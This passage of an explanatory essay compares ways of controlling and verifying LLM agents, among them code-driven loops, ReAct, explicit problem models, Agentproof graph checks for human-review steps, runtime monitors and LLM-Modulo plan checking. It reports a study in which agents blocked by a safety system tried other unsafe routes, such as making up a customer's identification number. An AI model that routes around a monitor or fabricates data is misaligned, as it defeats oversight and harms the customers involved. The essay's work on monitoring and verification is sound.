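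| Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model | 100 | 78.3% | 62.9% | 95.8% | 80.4% |

With the same model and a much lower step limit, LLM-as-Code scored 14.7 points higher overall. However, the overall scores probably don't cover the same tasks. Qi and colleagues built their agent for only the three areas shown, while the leaderboard's overall scores must include other tasks, because Holo3 leads the plain Sonnet agent by 8.3 points overall but by no more than 4.1 points in any of these areas.

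LLM-as-Code also leads the plain Sonnet agent, a fairer comparison, by 8 to 20 points in each of the three areas. But these results don't isolate the effect of control flow, because the two agents may also differ in their prompts, their tools, how they read the screen and how much work counts as one step. Isolating it would require a test in which the model runs the loop and everything else stays the same, and the researchers report no such test.

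Pan and colleagues' agents, however, did better with the harness's policy in prose than in code. Code makes some properties provable, but it doesn't necessarily make an agent more successful.

In LLM-as-Code, a model can add to the human programmer's control flow by proposing a new function, which the program adopts only if it passes a set of tests. From then on, the function's code runs the same steps every time. Qi and colleagues criticise agents that write a plan first, because such an agent will carry out the plan even if it is wrong. A wrong function could cause the same problem if the tests don't catch its mistake.

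### State spread through prose

After five pages, the loop's position is easy to find, because `summaries` has five entries and `address` holds the latest address. In a ReAct trajectory, a reader has to work out the position from the actions and observations. The agent may also write in a thought that three pages are left, but this count will be wrong if it has fetched one page twice.

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, argue that many planning failures come from this lack of an explicit description of the problem, rather than from poor reasoning. They divide the work into two stages, which can be separate prompts or parts of one prompt. In the first, the language model describes the problem without proposing a solution. In the second, it writes a plan using only that description. For the eight pages, the description might be:

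| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entities | Eight pages and a report |
| State | Whether each page is unread, fetched or summarised; whether the report exists |
| Actions | Fetch an unread page; summarise a fetched page; write the report once every page has a summary |
| Constraints | Fetch each page once; use only the listed pages |

This resembles a planning task in PDDL, but the model can write it in ordinary language. A reader can now check the plan against a fixed set of rules and spot a missing rule before the agent acts.

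The evidence that this improves plans is weak. Kumar and Rana compared the method with chain of thought and ReAct on tasks such as scheduling medication and planning routes. They rated selected answers themselves, describing constraint violations as "medium" for chain of thought, "medium-low" for ReAct and "low" for their own method. They didn't count the violations or report how many answers they rated. They say in the abstract that ablation studies confirmed the value of separating the two stages, but they report no results from those studies.

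A written description can also be wrong, and the plan will then follow the wrong rules. The survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations described the right problem. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These models are now old, but the gap shows that valid syntax doesn't guarantee a correct description. A validator that uses a wrong description can approve a harmful plan.

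An accurate description of the current state doesn't always stop an agent from attempting invalid actions. In the file-lock experiment, agents tried to move locked files even when their context included a correct table of the locks. Kumar and Rana say their method reduces risk but doesn't guarantee a correct plan. A harness can offer a firmer guarantee by keeping the state in variables, updating them after each action and blocking actions that the current state doesn't allow.

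### A program in several places

Reading the whole prompt may not reveal everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. Barke and Murali describe an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and records of earlier steps. Suppose the eight-page agent has a memory file from last week containing the note "page 5 needs a password, so skip it." The page no longer needs a password, but the agent still skips it, and nothing in the prompt explains why.

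Parts that look fine separately can also fail together. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, a prompt tells an agent to issue refunds, but none of the agent's tools shows whether the shop has received the returned item, so the agent cannot tell whether it should pay.

Barke and Murali suggest checking these parts together before the agent runs. For refunds, a program could check three things:

- The call to the refund tool has the right form, with an amount above zero and no higher than the price of the order.
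- The order number comes from the user or an earlier tool result, so the model can't make one up.
- No route leads to a refund before the shop has received the item.

Such checks work best when the parts stay fixed, because an agent that can rewrite its own memory, instructions or code may behave differently after the check. Some rules also use words that have no exact test. A program can decide whether an amount is above zero, but a rule against serving "rotten food" may need another model to judge the food, and that model can be wrong.

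Researchers also have to choose which events to record. Suppose page 3 redirects the agent to another address. One log may record this as one fetch and another as two, so a check that no page is fetched twice would pass with the first log and fail with the second. A log that records only an agent's reading and sending of emails will miss a password leak that happens between the two. For such cases, Barke and Murali suggest allowing agents to take only listed actions.

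### No fixed graph of possible runs

A developer can draw the eight-page loop as a graph in which fetching leads to summarising, and summarising leads either to the next page or to the report. The ReAct version has a graph too, but it contains little information, because the model can choose any action at any step. This graph allows 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to make eight fetches and then finish. Only 8! = 40,320 of them, about 0.24%, fetch every page, although a good model will nearly always choose one of these.

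Checks on graphs are more useful when developers write the workflow explicitly. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts such graphs from four widely used libraries for building agents. It makes six checks:

1. The agent can reach every end point from the start.
2. It can reach an end point from every step it might get to.
3. Every step except an end point leads to another step.
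4. Every connection from a step that chooses a route has a condition.
5. The workflow includes a step for a person.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

In one Agentproof example, an agent sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them. The developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. A test would find the missing connection only if it included a normal email, while Agentproof finds it without running the agent and prints the path to the dead end.

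A stricter version of the fifth check tests whether a person approves every sensitive action. Suppose the eight-page agent should email its report only after a person has reviewed it. The tool removes the review step from the graph and searches for a path from the start to the email step. Any path it finds is a way to send the report without a review, such as a shortcut that a developer added for urgent reports. If there is no path, every run that reaches the email step goes through the review first.

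Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into a small state machine, with states such as "no violation" and "violation", and searches every reachable combination of a workflow step and a machine state. A workflow with 12 steps and a rule with two states have at most 24 combinations. In one test, this search found a route that skipped a review. Ten random runs of the workflow had not taken that route.

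The result is only as reliable as the rule being checked. One of Xavier and colleagues' examples, called "deploy approval", requires approval to follow the deployment of new software, though presumably approval should come first. They define a violation as a second deployment before any approval, so a workflow that deployed once and never got approval would pass.

They tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included on purpose. Five had structural defects, and ten had no step for a person. The tool can find such defects, but these numbers don't measure how common they are in practice. In workflows built with one of the libraries, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it can miss a review step with another name. The six checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps, so speed isn't a problem.

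Agentproof ignores the conditions on connections, so it couldn't prove that the eight-page loop fetches every page. In the graph, the agent could move on to the report after one page. A reader of the code can rule this out, because a `for` loop goes through the whole list. A graph therefore supports weaker conclusions than the program it came from, though it is easier to check automatically.

Running the same tool on a ReAct agent would reveal little. The agent's graph has no dead ends, so it would pass the structural checks. If the agent could both request a review and send the report, it would fail the stricter approval check, because the model could always send the report before requesting a review. That warning would be correct, but every ReAct agent with those two actions would get it, however carefully it behaved.

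### Checking plans and actions from outside

When the graph doesn't settle what an agent will do, a separate program can still check its plans and actions. Dantas and colleagues classify these checks by when they take place:

| Time of check | What the program can examine | Example for the eight pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The full plan or workflow | Does the plan fetch every page? |
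| Before each action | The run so far and the proposed action | Has the agent fetched all eight pages before it tries to finish? |
| After the run | The full trajectory | Did this run fetch every page once? |

ReAct trajectories have been described as explicit and easy to follow, which makes them suitable for checking the order of events. But a program can check a thought or action only after the model has written it. A plan written as a graph can be checked before it runs, but only if the possible steps are known in advance. None of the systems reviewed could fully check an open-ended plan before it began.

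Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop for checking complete plans:

1. The language model writes a plan.
2. Separate programs or human experts check it.
3. If they find a mistake, they send an explanation back to the model.
4. The model writes another plan, and the loop continues until one passes.

Any plan that passes is valid under the checkers' rules, even if the model is unreliable. The loop doesn't guarantee a result, since the model may never write a valid plan.

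Checking the plan first also reduces the effect of compounding errors. If a 50-step plan has a 61% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is valid is 1 − 0.39⁴, or about 98%. The real benefit may be smaller, because a model can repeat the same mistake. But explaining the mistake to the model may make its next attempt better than an independent one.

The checkers need to be reliable. In an experiment described by Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, the results got worse because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Their claim that language models can't plan is out of date, but their argument for outside checks still holds, because even a strong planner sometimes writes an invalid plan.

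When an agent chooses actions as it goes, a program called a runtime monitor can check each one before it runs. In Barke and Murali's example, an agent looks up an order, checks the returns policy and tries to refund $127. The monitor has recorded that the customer hasn't sent the item back, so it blocks the refund. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return.

A monitor could make the ReAct version of the eight-page task safer too, by blocking repeated fetches and blocking `finish` until the agent has fetched every page. A reader could then prove that the agent never submits a report without fetching all eight. But the monitor can't make the agent fetch page 5. If the model keeps calling `finish` instead, the run will reach the step limit without producing a report.

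Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents often tried another unsafe route, such as making up a customer's identification number. The study used two fairly small models, so some failures may have come from a lack of ability.

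Offering the agent a permitted action may work better than only blocking a forbidden one. Agent-C, another system in the survey, constrains the model while it writes a tool call so the call follows the rules. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The evidence for all these methods is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty, including the claims about blocked actions and Agentproof. The systems they reviewed that check plans against formal models handled plans of only about 5 to 30 actions. Their survey is also incomplete, since a later search found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

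### Tasks without a known structure

The eight-page task is easy to write as a loop because someone has already chosen the pages. If the task were to find out why a company's sales had fallen, the agent would have to choose each page based on what it had already read, as it did for the question about the Colorado orogeny.

Qi and colleagues accept this limit. They say that their argument applies to workflows with a known structure, and that a model may be better at directing open-ended research or brainstorming. For open-ended work, they suggest a loop in which code sets the limits and the model chooses the steps. This loop is very close to a ReAct harness, so the two methods barely differ on such tasks.

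Code can still guarantee something useful in these cases. A program could let the model search freely for up to 50 steps, then reject any report that cites a page the agent never fetched. A reader of the code could prove that the agent had fetched every page cited in an accepted report, but not that it had found the right pages or understood them.

Moving control into code also takes programming time and can remove useful flexibility. Liu and colleagues got their best result from a single ReAct agent, which beat every version of two multi-agent systems. The single agent needed two to three times as many rounds of interaction, but it could look at each result before choosing the next step.

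### What readable plans offer

A prompted plan may be harder to analyse than code, but it is much easier to read than a neural network's parameters. Yao and colleagues presented this as an advantage of ReAct, because people can inspect and correct an agent's reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue more broadly, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, that language agents make people less likely to lose control of advanced AI. They point out that these agents store their goals in ordinary language that people can read, and that because the agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires, people can predict their behaviour much as they predict each other's.

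If an old note makes the eight-page agent skip page 5, a developer can read through its memory, find the note and delete it. If training had caused the same behaviour, the developer would have to find the cause somewhere in billions of parameters. The harness also records every fetch, so the developer can see what the agent did whether or not its thoughts explain why.

This advantage depends on the plan being in the text. It is smaller when a developer trains planning instructions into the model, as MiniMax did, or gives users only a summary of the reasoning. Code shares this advantage over model parameters. The eight-page loop is as readable as the prompt, and its text determines the order of the steps.

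A readable plan may also be a poor guide to the result. Liu and colleagues scored the plans and finished work of 24 combinations of models and agent designs, and found no significant link between the plan scores and the scores for the finished work. The quality of the agents' code was a better predictor. One agent using DeepSeek-R1 matched the best models on its plans, but its task success rate was 66% lower.
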